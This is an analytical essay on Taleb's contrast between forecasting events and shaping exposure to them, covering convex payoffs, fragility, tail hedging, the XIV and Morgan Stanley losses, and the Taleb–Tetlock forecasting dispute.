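# Taleb's x and f(x): managing exposure instead of forecasting events

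## The event, the exposure, and the case for changing the exposure

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American essayist and former options trader, writes about rare events and the damage they do. In most of that work, he distinguishes an uncertain event or quantity, x, from its effect on a particular person, firm or society, f(x), which he calls the exposure or the payoff. He argues that people who face uncertainty put most of their effort into forecasting x, when changing f(x) is often easier and does them more good. The idea comes from finance, where traders write contracts on prices they do not control, and Taleb has since applied it to medicine, research policy and personal life. Some forecasters think he undervalues prediction, and some investors think he underestimates the cost of protection.

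The best-known illustration comes from Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness* (2001). At a meeting in the New York office of an investment house, colleagues asked Taleb for his view of the stock market. He put the chance of a slight rise over the next week at about 70%. Someone then pointed out that he had bet heavily on a fall by selling futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Taleb saw no contradiction, because he thought the market would probably rise but could fall a lot if it fell.

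Suppose, for example, that each week the index has a 70% chance of rising by 1 and a 30% chance of falling by 10. Its average weekly change is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. Someone who bets on a fall loses money in seven weeks out of ten but still gains 2.3 a week on average. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, retells the story with an angry manager and a traders' saying, "You do not eat forecasts, but P/L" (profit and loss).

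Taleb calls the mathematics trivial. The trader in his story was still forecasting, because the average of −2.3 depends on a guess about how far the market might fall. If the −10 were −2, the average would be +0.1, and betting on a fall would be a bad bet. The story shows that the probability of an event is different from the average gain or loss that comes with it, but it does not show that anyone can do without a view of x.

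In the story, x was the movement of the index and f(x) was −x, since the trader gained a point for every point the index lost. Other people had other exposures to the same index. Section 3.10 of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of unemployment in Senegal, which affects the accounts of the International Monetary Fund, a lender to governments, but presumably does not affect the reader's grandmother. Similarly, rain on a Saturday in a dry month is worth money to a farmer but ruins an outdoor concert. The concert organiser can't stop the rain but can hire a tent, and then a wet Saturday costs no more than the hire. Taleb's fullest treatment of the theme is *Antifragile* (2012), where part of chapter 17 is titled "Conflation of Events and Exposure".

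### Curved payoffs and the test for fragility

The trader's exposure was a straight line, so twice the fall brought twice the gain. Taleb says he knows of no real exposure that is truly straight, and most of his argument depends on the curve. A payoff is convex when a rise in x adds more than an equal fall takes away, and concave when it adds less. In 1906 the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published an inequality showing that if f is convex, the average of f(x) is at least as large as f of the average x, and if f is concave, it is at most as large.

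The technical appendix to *Antifragile*, *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, gives an example from public finance. A government expects unemployment of 9%, and its model predicts a deficit of 200 billion in the local currency. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, average unemployment is still 9%, so the forecast of x is right. But the average deficit is (75 + 550)/2 = 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than the government expected.

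Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, turn this gap into a measure. Pick a level x and a distance d, and compute

½ [f(x + d) + f(x − d)] − f(x).

For the budget balance, the result is −112.5 billion. If f counts gains as positive, a negative result means variation around x does harm on average, and the exposure is fragile over that range. A positive result means variation helps on average. For small d, the expression is roughly ½d² times the second derivative of f, so doubling the width of the swings roughly quadruples the harm or benefit.

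A cruder test for fragility, which needs no formula, is to double the stress and see whether the harm more than doubles. This is equivalent to setting d equal to x in the formula. If zero stress does no harm, the expression is negative exactly when doubling the stress more than doubles the harm. Chapter 18 of *Antifragile*, *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, takes its title from a rabbinical story that illustrates this effect. A king swore to crush his son with a large stone, and an adviser suggested cutting it into pebbles and pelting the boy with those, which would add up to the same weight but do far less harm.

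In the same chapter Taleb applies the idea to traffic. If 90,000 cars use the roads in one hour and 110,000 in the next, drivers lose much more time than if 100,000 use them in each hour. By his rough estimate, 10% more cars can add 50% to travel time. A city could forecast the average number of cars perfectly and still know little about the delays.

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, give a reason to expect this pattern in anything breakable that has lasted. Small shocks far outnumber large ones. For example, there are close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If harm rose in proportion to the size of the shock, the tiny earthquakes would together have destroyed our houses long ago. So anything still standing must suffer almost no harm from small shocks and disproportionate harm from large ones, up to the point where it breaks.

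Taleb and Douady formally define fragility using the bad end of the distribution. They set a danger level K below the centre of the range. For every outcome worse than K, they multiply its distance from the centre by its probability, then add up the results. Fragility at K is the rate at which this sum grows as the downside spreads out. They prove that an object inherits fragility from an outside source of stress exactly when its payoff is concave on the loss side, and they sort payoffs into four types. In the table, "fat" means that rare extreme values account for much of the total.

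| Shape of the payoff | Tail of losses | Tail of gains | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | Fat | Thin | Fragile |
| Concave for losses, convex for gains | Fat | Fat | Fragile |
| Convex for losses, concave for gains | Thin | Thin | Robust |
| Convex | Thin | Fat | Antifragile |

Taleb coined the word in the last row in his answer to *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), a survey by the online magazine Edge, and used it for anything that benefits on average from variability. The definition in the papers is stricter. A venture that gains from turbulence in most years but may one day bankrupt its owner is not antifragile, because, as Taleb and West put it, "to do well one must first survive".

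### Thales and the argument in four premises

Taleb's favourite historical case is Thales of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC. Tired of hearing that philosophers could not make money, Thales put down deposits for the use of olive presses and made a fortune when a large harvest drove up demand. Aristotle, who tells the story in the *Politics*, has Thales foresee the harvest from the stars. In a talk at Stanford, *How Things Gain from Disorder* (2013), Taleb instead treats the deposits as an option, which gave Thales the right to use the presses but no obligation to do so. A poor harvest would have cost him only the deposits, so he could have been wrong many times and still come out ahead. In *Antifragile*, Taleb writes that Thales put himself in a position to profit from "his lack of knowledge".

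Nobody can now check which reading is right. Aristotle does say that Thales got the presses cheaply because nobody bid against him, which matters to Taleb's reading. If the owners had guessed how much the presses would be worth in a good harvest, they would have wanted larger deposits, and the same option would have been a worse bargain.

Set out step by step, the case for working on f(x) has four premises:

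1. Nobody can predict the extreme values of x well, and those values matter most.
2. People know f better than they know x.
3. People can change f, while they can seldom change x.
4. Under a well-chosen f, mistakes about x cost little.

If all four hold, effort spent on f will usually return more than effort spent on forecasting.

The appendix to *Antifragile* supports the claim about extremes with a calculation. Under the normal distribution, or bell curve, a value more than three standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 740 observations. Raising the estimate of the standard deviation by 5% increases that probability by 60%, while lowering it by 5% reduces the probability by 40%. The two errors do not cancel, and they grow quickly as the event gets rarer. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which is the wrong model for fat-tailed quantities such as war deaths.

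In the prologue to *Antifragile*, which Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications* quotes at length, Taleb writes that it is far easier to tell whether something is fragile (a property of f) than to predict the event (x) that will harm it. An engineer can find a cracked beam without knowing when the next earthquake will come.

### Ways of changing an exposure

Options are the purest example of changing exposure without forecasting the event. In his *Book Review* of *Antifragile* on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes an option on oil. Oil costs $10, and for $1 a buyer gets the right to purchase some at $10 next year. If the price is then $8, the buyer lets the right lapse and loses the $1 fee. If it is $12, the buyer gains $1 after the fee, as much as the buyer could have lost. But if the price could reach $110, the possible gain is $99 and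 the possible loss is still $1. The buyer knows no more about where oil is heading, but the option has changed the payoff at price x from x − 10 to max(x − 10, 0) − 1, so the loss can't exceed $1. Insurance similarly limits the loss from a house fire.

Spare capacity flattens the steep part of the curve. Taleb's example is European airports, which run so close to their limits that a small backlog, with perhaps 5% more planes in the sky, leaves passengers sleeping on the floor. Idle gates would absorb the extra planes, though they would stand empty on most days. Cash in the bank and a small mortgage protect a household in the same way.

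The barbell combines something very safe with something very risky and leaves out the middle. A saver who keeps 90% in cash and puts 10% into ventures that may fail can lose at most 10%, inflation aside, and still benefits if a venture succeeds enormously. A saver who puts everything into assets of moderate risk relies on somebody's estimate that the risk is moderate. The appendix to *Antifragile* recommends the barbell because it fixes the worst case in advance. It also describes an investor who knows that they cannot tell how two securities will behave. This investor first sets aside in cash whatever they cannot bear to lose, and only then divides the rest. Taleb extends the pattern to careers, with a very safe occupation followed by a speculative one.

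Research can also have a convex payoff, and nobody has to sell it to the researcher. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012) argues that convexity is easier to attain than knowledge, and that trial and error works when failures cost little and the possible success is very large. He cites the search for antimicrobial drugs in the 1920s, when Gerhard Domagk and others tried hundreds of dyes with little understanding of the biology. Two of his rules for funders are therefore to lower the cost of each trial and to spread the money over as many trials as possible.

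### Testing the premises

The claim that people know f better than x has clear exceptions. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb notes that a payoff that flattens out at both ends has thinner tails than x, even when x is very fat-tailed, and that a payoff that is steep at both ends has fatter tails than x. Delay in a queue is an everyday example of a function that is steep at one end. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average delay is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use, so going from 90% to 99% of capacity multiplies the delay by ten. In this case x cannot pass 100% and is fairly easy to forecast, but f(x) has no ceiling, and near full capacity a small error in x causes a large error in f(x).

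Taleb can reply that he needs only the shape of f, and that a planner who sees the curve steepen already has reason to add capacity. Taleb and Douady compare this to measuring a child with an inaccurate ruler, which will not give the child's height but will show that the child is growing. That seems right within the tested range. But a bridge loaded to half its limit may show no curve, and then the part of f that matters most lies where nobody has measured. Designing a payoff oneself does not guarantee that it will work either. The bank Morgan Stanley correctly expected the American housing slump but lost $10 billion on a hedge against it.

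Sometimes people can change x but not f. In the cancer treatments that Taleb and West discuss, the doctor chooses the dose, x, and the tumour's biology determines f. If the benefit is a convex function of the dose, giving 120% of a dose followed by 80% works better than giving two doses of 100%. Studying f is still right, but the doctor uses the knowledge to choose a better pattern of doses.

The larger difficulty is cost. In the oil example, a seller who knew that the price might reach $110 would not sell the option for $1. Alexander raises this objection to the whole of *Antifragile*. Banking jobs are fragile, but bankers are paid well partly to compensate for that. Advice to seek convexity helps only if people systematically underprice it, and he is not sure the book ever defends this assumption. He suggests Taleb would answer that people underestimate rare events. That may be true, but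 it is a claim about people's beliefs about x, and it needs its own evidence.

Taleb concedes part of the point in the 2012 essay. A financial option has a seller who charges for it, so its price tends to rule out easy profits, whereas the gains from research come at nobody's expense. When critics compared his proposals to buying lottery tickets, he answered that lotteries are overpriced and have a known top prize, while a discovery has no known upper limit. His answer is a good one for research funding but a much weaker one for an investor who wants to buy protection.

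To judge whether a hedge is worth its price, that investor still has to estimate how often crashes happen, though not when the next one will come. A hedge that costs 1 a year and pays 15 in a crash makes money on average if crashes come more often than once in fifteen years, and loses money if they are rarer. A hedge that loses money on average can still be worth buying if it prevents ruin. Householders sensibly pay more for fire insurance than they get back on average, because an uninsured fire could ruin them.

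In 2020, after share prices had plunged with the pandemic, Taleb argued publicly with Cliff Asness, a founder of the investment firm AQR Capital Management, about tail hedging, the practice of buying options that pay out in a crash. Taleb advises Universa, a fund that sells such protection. Asness held that over the years the premiums cost investors more than the payouts bring in, and that someone who fears a crash does better to own fewer shares. Taleb argued that nobody can judge a hedge apart from what it protects; a section of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* is titled "The Inseparability of Insurance and Insured". An investor with a hedge can hold more shares, and the extra return on those shares should be counted when judging the hedge. This is a fair correction to any study that looks at the options alone, but it does not make the hedge a good buy at every price. Holding fewer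 shares, as Asness suggested, also changes f, so the two men were comparing the costs of two exposures, which depend on how often markets crash and how far they fall.

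## Why a correct forecast can still lose money

A forecaster can be right about how often markets crash and badly wrong about how far they fall. Taleb (2020) builds a general argument on this difference in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. A binary forecast gives a probability for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a candidate will win an election or whether a patient will survive the year. An open-ended payoff grows or shrinks with the size of the event and has no known limit. The deaths in a war, the depth of a recession and the cost of an illness are open-ended.

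A contract that pays a fixed sum if something happens is poor protection against an open-ended loss. Taleb compares it to a health policy that pays a lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the treatment costs. A firm that fears a financial collapse has the same problem, because it can't know in advance how much money it will need.

### What the exceedance probability leaves out

Suppose someone cares about values of x above a threshold K. The expected payoff from those values is

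∫ f(x) p(x) dx, taken from K to infinity,

which weights every outcome beyond the threshold by its probability. A tempting shortcut takes the payoff at the threshold and multiplies it by the exceedance probability:

f(K) × P(x > K).

If f is constant above K, as it is for a fixed-sum bet, the two figures are equal. If f keeps rising above K, the shortcut is too low by an amount that depends on the tail.

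For f(x) = x, the ratio of the full figure to the shortcut is the average of all values above K, divided by K. Under a normal distribution, values far above a high threshold are so rare that this average is only slightly more than K, and the ratio tends to 1 as K rises. The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. If its minimum value is 1, the probability of exceeding K is K^(−α), where α is the tail index. The full figure is then α/(α − 1) × K^(1−α) and the shortcut gives K × K^(−α) = K^(1−α), so the ratio stays at α/(α − 1) however high the threshold is.

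| Chance of exceeding K | Ratio, normal distribution | Ratio, Pareto with α = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 7.25 |
| 1% | 1.15 | 7.25 |
| 0.1% | 1.09 | 7.25 |
| 0.01% | 1.06 | 7.25 |

A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.16 matches the "80/20" rule, such as 20% of people owning 80% of the land. In that distribution, 1% of values are above 53. The shortcut of multiplying this threshold by the probability of exceeding it gives 53 × 0.01 = 0.53, but the values above 53 average 384, so the true figure is 384 × 0.01 = 3.84. The gap is wider if harm grows with the square of x. The ratio of the true figure to the shortcut's is then α/(α − 2) for a tail index α above 2, and the expected harm is infinite for a tail index of 2 or less.

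In principle, enough binary forecasts could recover the amount the shortcut misses. When f(x) = x, that amount equals the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each threshold above K. But in the 80/20 case, recovering 90% of it would require forecasts for thresholds up to nearly two million times K.

Small errors in the probability can also become large errors in the expected payoff. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb starts with a Pareto distribution that has a 2% chance of exceeding 24.2, then lowers the tail index until the chance is 4%. The expected payoff from values above 24.2 rises about 37-fold. This example is extreme because the tail index falls from about 1.23 to 1.01, close to 1, where the average becomes infinite. The effect is much smaller when the tail is thinner. If the tail index starts at 3, doubling a 2% probability in the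 same way multiplies the expected payoff by only about 2.2.

Taleb uses the ratio to reinterpret surveys in which people overestimate deaths from rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes. Psychologists have read this as a bias. Taleb replies that people don't necessarily separate the probability of a danger from its possible size, so an inflated probability may be a sensible response to the expected harm. He accepts the laboratory results for bets with stated odds and fixed prizes. His calculation shows that the survey answers could be sensible guides to action, but he offers no experiment showing that people were thinking about size. The answers were still wrong as estimates of the number of deaths, which is what the surveys asked for.

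### When the probability falls and the payoff rises

Greater uncertainty can make a success both less likely and more valuable. Taleb's example is the lognormal distribution, a common model for prices in which the logarithm of x follows a bell curve with standard deviation sigma. If sigma rises while the mean of x stays fixed, very small values become more likely, and a few very large values balance them.

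| | Sigma = 1 | Sigma = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that x exceeds its mean | 31% | 16% |
| Expected payoff from values above the mean, as a share of the mean | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Average of the values above the mean, as a multiple of the mean | 2.2 | 5.3 |

When sigma doubles, a bet that pays a fixed sum if x beats its mean loses almost half its value, while the value of an option that pays the excess over the mean rises from 0.38 to 0.68 of the mean. Similarly, a venture capital investor may reasonably prefer the project that is less likely to succeed. An adviser judged only on how many picks succeeded would have a reason to recommend the likelier one.

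Records of binary forecasts are also much steadier than records of profit. A yes-or-no forecast can be wrong by at most 1, so no single event can dominate a long series. For example, the chance that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin produce 750 or more heads is less than one in a billion billion. A trader with an open-ended exposure, however, can lose years of profit in one day.

### The volatility fund

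Taleb illustrates this with an imaginary fund that profits when markets are calm. Each day it earns f(x) = 1 − x², where x is the size of the day's price move. It gains 1 on a day without movement, breaks even on a move of 1 and loses on anything larger. The fund predicts that the average daily move will be below 1. Here are two possible weeks of seven days:

| Daily moves | Average move | Daily payoffs | Total |
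|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | +2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −24 | −18 |

The forecast is right by the same margin both times, but the fund loses 18 instead of gaining 2 when all the movement happens in one day.

Taleb presents this as a simplified version of what happened to XIV, a Credit Suisse investment product that collapsed on 5 February 2018. He writes that XIV went bust even though it had predicted volatility correctly. But according to the US appeals court opinion in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (Second Circuit, 2021), XIV was a note whose value moved by formula in the opposite direction to an index of futures on the VIX, a measure of how much volatility investors expect in American shares. The buyers did any forecasting. The offering documents stated that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is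 zero" (ETNs are exchange-traded notes).

XIV collapsed because of an enormous move in x, not because of the curve in Taleb's formula, since XIV's payoff within a single day was close to a straight line. Products like XIV helped cause that move. Suppose a note is worth 100 and its issuer has sold 100 of VIX futures short. If the futures rise by 10%, the note falls to 90 while the short position grows to 110. To reduce the short position to 90, the issuer must buy 20 of futures, which pushes their price up further.

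*The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes this feedback loop. American shares had fallen about 4% that day, and other traders knew that the issuers would have to buy before 4:15 p.m. At 4:08, about a quarter of the VIX futures market changed hands within one minute. Investors who later sued Credit Suisse alleged that such a fall in shares should have raised the futures by 15 to 25%, but that the futures rose by nearly 100%. The value of a note fell from $115.55 on the Friday to $4.22 on the Monday, according to *Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down* (2018), a report by the website ETF.com.

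XIV's value climbed for most of 2010 to 2018, which makes it a good example of a steady record hiding a ruinous exposure. It is a weaker example of a correct forecast that lost money. It also makes x harder to separate from f(x), because when many people hold the same exposure, their hedging can affect the event.

### Morgan Stanley's housing trade

Morgan Stanley's failed hedge of 2007, which Taleb says cost the bank $10 billion, fits his argument. In his account, the position would gain from a mild fall in the housing market but lose heavily from a severe one.

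Banks had pooled risky "subprime" home loans and sold slices of the pools. The lowest slices took the first losses, while the top ones, rated AAA, lost money only after the slices below them were wiped out. Morgan Stanley's traders bet against about $2 billion of low-rated subprime securities, Risk.net reported in *More subprime writedowns at Morgan Stanley*. The bet cost money every month, so to cover it the traders bought about $14 billion of AAA slices, which they thought would keep paying even if the market fell.

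The bet against the low-rated securities could gain at most about $2 billion, so a fall of one-seventh in the $14 billion of AAA slices was enough to cancel that gain. In *Morgan's hedge howler*, a post on his BBC blog, the journalist Robert Peston (2007) says that the trade worked for months before losses on the loans exceeded all precedent. By December the bank valued the AAA slices at 30 to 35 cents on the dollar. That is a loss of $9.1 to $9.8 billion, or $7.1 to $7.8 billion after subtracting the $2 billion gain. This rough estimate is close to the $7.8 billion subprime loss that Peston reports.

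Other figures are higher. Risk.net's total of $9.4 billion includes writedowns on other mortgage assets, and Euromoney's *Sideways* attributes a $9 billion loss to Howie Hubler, the trader behind the position. Taleb's $10 billion is somewhat high, but he describes the shape of the exposure correctly. Morgan Stanley's finance chief, Colm Kelleher, says in *Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch reveal billions more subprime damage* (Risk.net, 2007), "We were on the wrong side of a negative convexity trade", meaning that the payoff was concave.

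Kelleher added that the traders had expected losses within a certain range and that the market fell beyond it. They were right that subprime securities would fall but wrong about how far. A better forecast of the size would have saved them, but so would examining the payoff. That November, Morgan Stanley (2007) disclosed that at the end of August it would have lost $10.4 billion on its subprime positions if everything had defaulted and it had recovered nothing. Calculating that figure required no view of house prices. The figure alone would not have been reason enough to sell, because any large bond portfolio would show an alarming loss if every bond in it defaulted. The traders kept the position because they thought such losses on AAA securities were nearly impossible, which was a judgement about x.

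### What decision theory already says

Decision theory already covers this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Taleb's integral applies the same rule to payoffs above K. Anyone who follows the rule properly will not confuse a probability with an expected payoff, and will see why the trader who expected a rise could sensibly bet on a fall.

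Taleb mostly adds a criticism of practice. Many banks measure risk by "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed only, say, 1% of the time. This is the threshold K, and it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. If two banks both report a value at risk of 100 million, their average loss beyond that point is about 115 million for the one with normally distributed losses and 725 million for the one with 80/20 losses. Risk managers already have a measure that captures this difference, called expected shortfall, and Taleb's ratio shows how much the choice between the two measures matters.

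He also points to cases where the standard rule gives little help. When the tail index is barely above 1, the expected payoff depends almost entirely on a parameter that nobody can estimate well. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), a companion entry in philosophy, lists the related problems of unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

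Taleb goes further and says that cost-benefit analysis fails when ruin is possible. Suppose a daily bet either triples a gambler's whole fortune or wipes it out, with equal chances. The average fortune grows by half each day, yet after ten days only one gambler in 1,024 has any money left. The statistician William Briggs replies in *Taleb's Curious Views On Probability* that ruin poses no special difficulty for cost-benefit analysis. Briggs is right that the analysis can handle this bet, since a gambler who gives ruin a low enough utility will refuse it. But Taleb's objection does apply to anyone who looks only at average wealth.

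### Forecasting the right quantity

The imaginary fund also made an avoidable mistake, because it forecast the wrong quantity. Its total payoff over seven days is 7 minus the sum of the squared moves, so it makes money only if the average squared move is below 1. That average is 0.71 in the calm week and 3.57 in the week with the large move. A fund that had forecast squared moves, which is how traders usually measure volatility, would have seen that its profit depended on there being no large moves. Taleb makes a similar point when he blames the loss on a "naive" forecast of the average. But he also concludes that risk management is about changing the payoff function "rather than making 'good forecasts'", and the example supports forecasting f(x) as much as it supports changing it.

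The best argument for changing the payoff is that f(x) may be much harder to forecast than x. Suppose the only movement is an occasional daily move of 5. The fund breaks even if that move comes once in 25 days, and you can tell from a year or two of records whether it comes more often. If the occasional move is 50, the break-even rate is once in 2,500 trading days, or about ten years. Even if moves of 50 came at exactly that rate, the fund would have a 37% chance of going ten years without one and recording no losses.

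A contract that limited the fund's loss to 24 on any day would make a move of 50 no worse than a move of 5. The fund would have to pay for that protection, and it would still need to know how often moves of 5 or more occur. It could learn that from a few years of data, because each day either has such a move or doesn't.

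## The dispute with Tetlock and the forecasters

Forecasters do best on yes-or-no questions with plenty of past cases to learn from. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has scored people's answers to political questions of this kind since the 1980s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation, and Taleb praised the book in *The Black Swan* (2007). Taleb attacked Tetlock's later work, which found that some people forecast well and that others can learn to.

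### The joint paper and the "masquerade"

Taleb and Tetlock first tried to work together. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they call yes-or-no forecasts "binaries" and open-ended exposures "vanilla", and warn that hedging a vanilla exposure with binary bets can be disastrous. They give the example of the First World War, in a passage that Hedge Fund Alpha reprints in *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people.

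Taleb and Tetlock never finished the paper. Tetlock had invited Taleb to help design forecasting exercises for IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, but Taleb refused. In tweets collected on Taleb's website, Tetlock blames the split partly on Taleb's manners on Twitter and partly on his unwillingness to assign probabilities to extreme risks.

The dispute reached the journals with covid, when the epidemiologist John Ioannidis wanted more reliable data before governments acted. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that pandemic deaths have a tail index below 1, so past averages are almost no guide to future tolls. They explain that because infections multiply, small errors in the growth rate become enormous errors in the number of deaths. For example, if the total growth r over some period follows an exponential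 distribution, which is fairly well behaved, with an average of 2, then the size of the epidemic, e^r, has a Pareto tail with an index of 0.5 and an infinite average.

Taleb and colleagues accept that people can sometimes forecast the probability that such a variable will pass a threshold. But they call these probabilities "essentially useless for risk management purposes", because an insurer's payout depends on the size of the loss. They also refer to the "superforecasting" masquerade, and write in a footnote that assessing tails through "sports-like" tournaments "violates elementary probability theory".

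### What the tournaments measured

IARPA sponsored four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015 and supported five university teams, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit their win to training against common biases, incentives for careful reasoning in teams and prediction markets, and better algorithms for combining forecasts. They also put the best performers, the superforecasters, together in elite teams.

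The tournaments used the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), a reply to the masquerade charge, reports results on more than 400 questions. The project's average scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This is good evidence of skill, especially since IARPA oversaw the scoring.

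However, the organisers picked only events that experts thought 10% to 90% likely, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria in 2013, because nobody can show much skill on questions nearly certain or nearly random. The Brier score is also a poor guide to skill on rarer events. A forecaster who gives 1% to events whose true chance is 0.01% overstates their probability a hundredfold, but the average penalty for this error is only 0.0001.

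Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasting a war with millions of deaths would need other methods. They suggest asking forecasters for whole probability distributions and using a logarithmic score, which penalises them far more for dismissing an event that then happens. They write that assessing tails "never was the goal". "Masquerade" seems an unfair description of a programme that tested what IARPA asked it to test.

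### False alarms and unstated probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that better forecasts help people who mainly want to avoid disaster. They use signal detection theory, which describes how well someone separates real signals from noise. A government that sounds the alarm on weak evidence will catch more real threats but also respond to more harmless cases. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. The figures below are hypothetical, but the skill levels roughly match tournament results.

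| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Taleb wants society to move down the table and accept more false alarms. Tetlock wants fewer false alarms in each row, and a government can do both. Suppose it faces 1,000 possible threats, of which 10 are real. Catching 84% of the real ones would mean about 495 false alarms with superforecasters and 663 with ordinary forecasters. If each response is expensive, avoiding 168 needless ones would save a lot of money.

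It is unclear whether superforecasters would keep this advantage when so few threats are real. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and they say nobody knows how quickly. The table also gives every threat equal weight. A forecaster who misses two enormous disasters out of ten gets the same hit rate as one who misses two small ones.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo concede that there are "frivolous risk claims", and they limit their call for precaution to fat-tailed processes that multiply and threaten a whole system. In their stronger argument, Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can decide which claims are frivolous without judging how likely they are. It is easy to invent a story in which the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, destroys the world. People who dismiss that story but prepare for a pandemic are treating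 the collider disaster as less probable, even if they never write down a number. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto a new technology.

Taleb's restriction rules out car crashes without an estimate of how often they happen, because one crash doesn't spread to the next town. But it doesn't rank the dangers that remain, and deciding whether a genetically modified crop is among them also requires judging how likely its harm is to spread. In the 2023 answer, Taleb and his co-authors say decisions should reflect the shape of the whole distribution, but a distribution is itself a set of probabilities. Tetlock seems right on this point.

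The objection doesn't show that the unstated probabilities need to be precise, though. A household can sensibly insure against fire and ignore meteorites without knowing either probability to within a factor of ten. The objection also doesn't show that tournaments improve judgements about very rare events.

Tetlock and his co-authors agree that society should do "much more contingency planning" for systemic risks, but they add that such planning gets expensive quickly. In an April 2020 tweet, Tetlock cited chapter 11 of *Superforecasting* (2015), his book with the journalist Dan Gardner, for the view that nobody can prepare for every threat. People therefore have to set priorities, which requires forecasting. In the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors ask what a prudent American president would have done differently if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised his probability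 of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

### Taleb's answer

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reply mainly with mathematics. If harm is simply the size of x, the expected harm from outcomes above K is

K × P(x > K) + ∫ P(x > t) dt, with t running from K to infinity.

The product is the threshold shortcut from the previous section, and the integral is the amount it misses. Taleb and colleagues conclude that a good record of forecasting P(x > K) provides no information about the total.

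They also show that a small error in a probability can correspond to an unlimited error in size. In the 80/20 distribution, 1% of outcomes exceed 53. If the true probability is 0.5%, the matching size is 96, and if it is 2%, the size is 29. As the probability approaches zero, the size grows without limit. They prove that when uncertainty about the probability follows a beta distribution, a standard choice, the average matching size can be infinite. The proof depends on letting the probability come arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who is sure that it lies between 0.5% and 2% would put the size between 29 and 96, a wide but finite range.

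Taleb and colleagues then ask whether refining the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in any practical situation. It would matter to a shipping company that can avoid a loss of 100 by paying 16 to reroute its ships, because the company should pay at 17% but not at 15%. An insurer selling cover for a fixed sum would need to charge about 13% more. But Taleb is right that most plans would stay the same, because few decisions depend on so small a difference. Tetlock's example of a move from 1% to 10% would change many more plans. Neither paper gives a case in which a better tournament forecast changed a decision.

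Tetlock and colleagues also asked Taleb to publish the results of his hedging strategies. Taleb and colleagues answered that a single trading record can't settle a mathematical question, and asked why people with such remarkable forecasting skills needed public and charitable money.

The two sides disagree about what their joint 2013 paper claims. Tetlock and colleagues cite it as recognising that the two programmes are complementary, while Taleb and colleagues say it claims "the exact opposite" for fat-tailed variables. The abstract is closer to Taleb's reading, since it stresses how poorly binaries capture real exposures, but it doesn't say that yes-or-no forecasts are useless for other purposes. Tetlock's side also describes the paper as a failed attempt at integration, which is hard to reconcile with citing it as an agreement.

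### Testing both sides on the 80/20 distribution

The share of expected harm that the tournaments leave out depends on how heavy the tail is. In a Pareto distribution with tail index α above 1, outcomes beyond exceedance probability p account for a share p^((α−1)/α) of total expected harm. The table compares the 80/20 distribution with a thinner-tailed one.

| Outcomes with exceedance probability below | Share of expected harm, α = 1.16 | Share of expected harm, α = 3 |
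|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 53% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 1% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 33% | 0.5% |

Tournament questions cover events with a probability of about 10% or more. If harms follow the 80/20 distribution, a forecaster could answer every such question perfectly and still have no direct information about the rarer outcomes, which cause 73% of the expected harm. A third of the expected harm comes from outcomes so rare that no tournament could collect enough cases to score forecasts of them.

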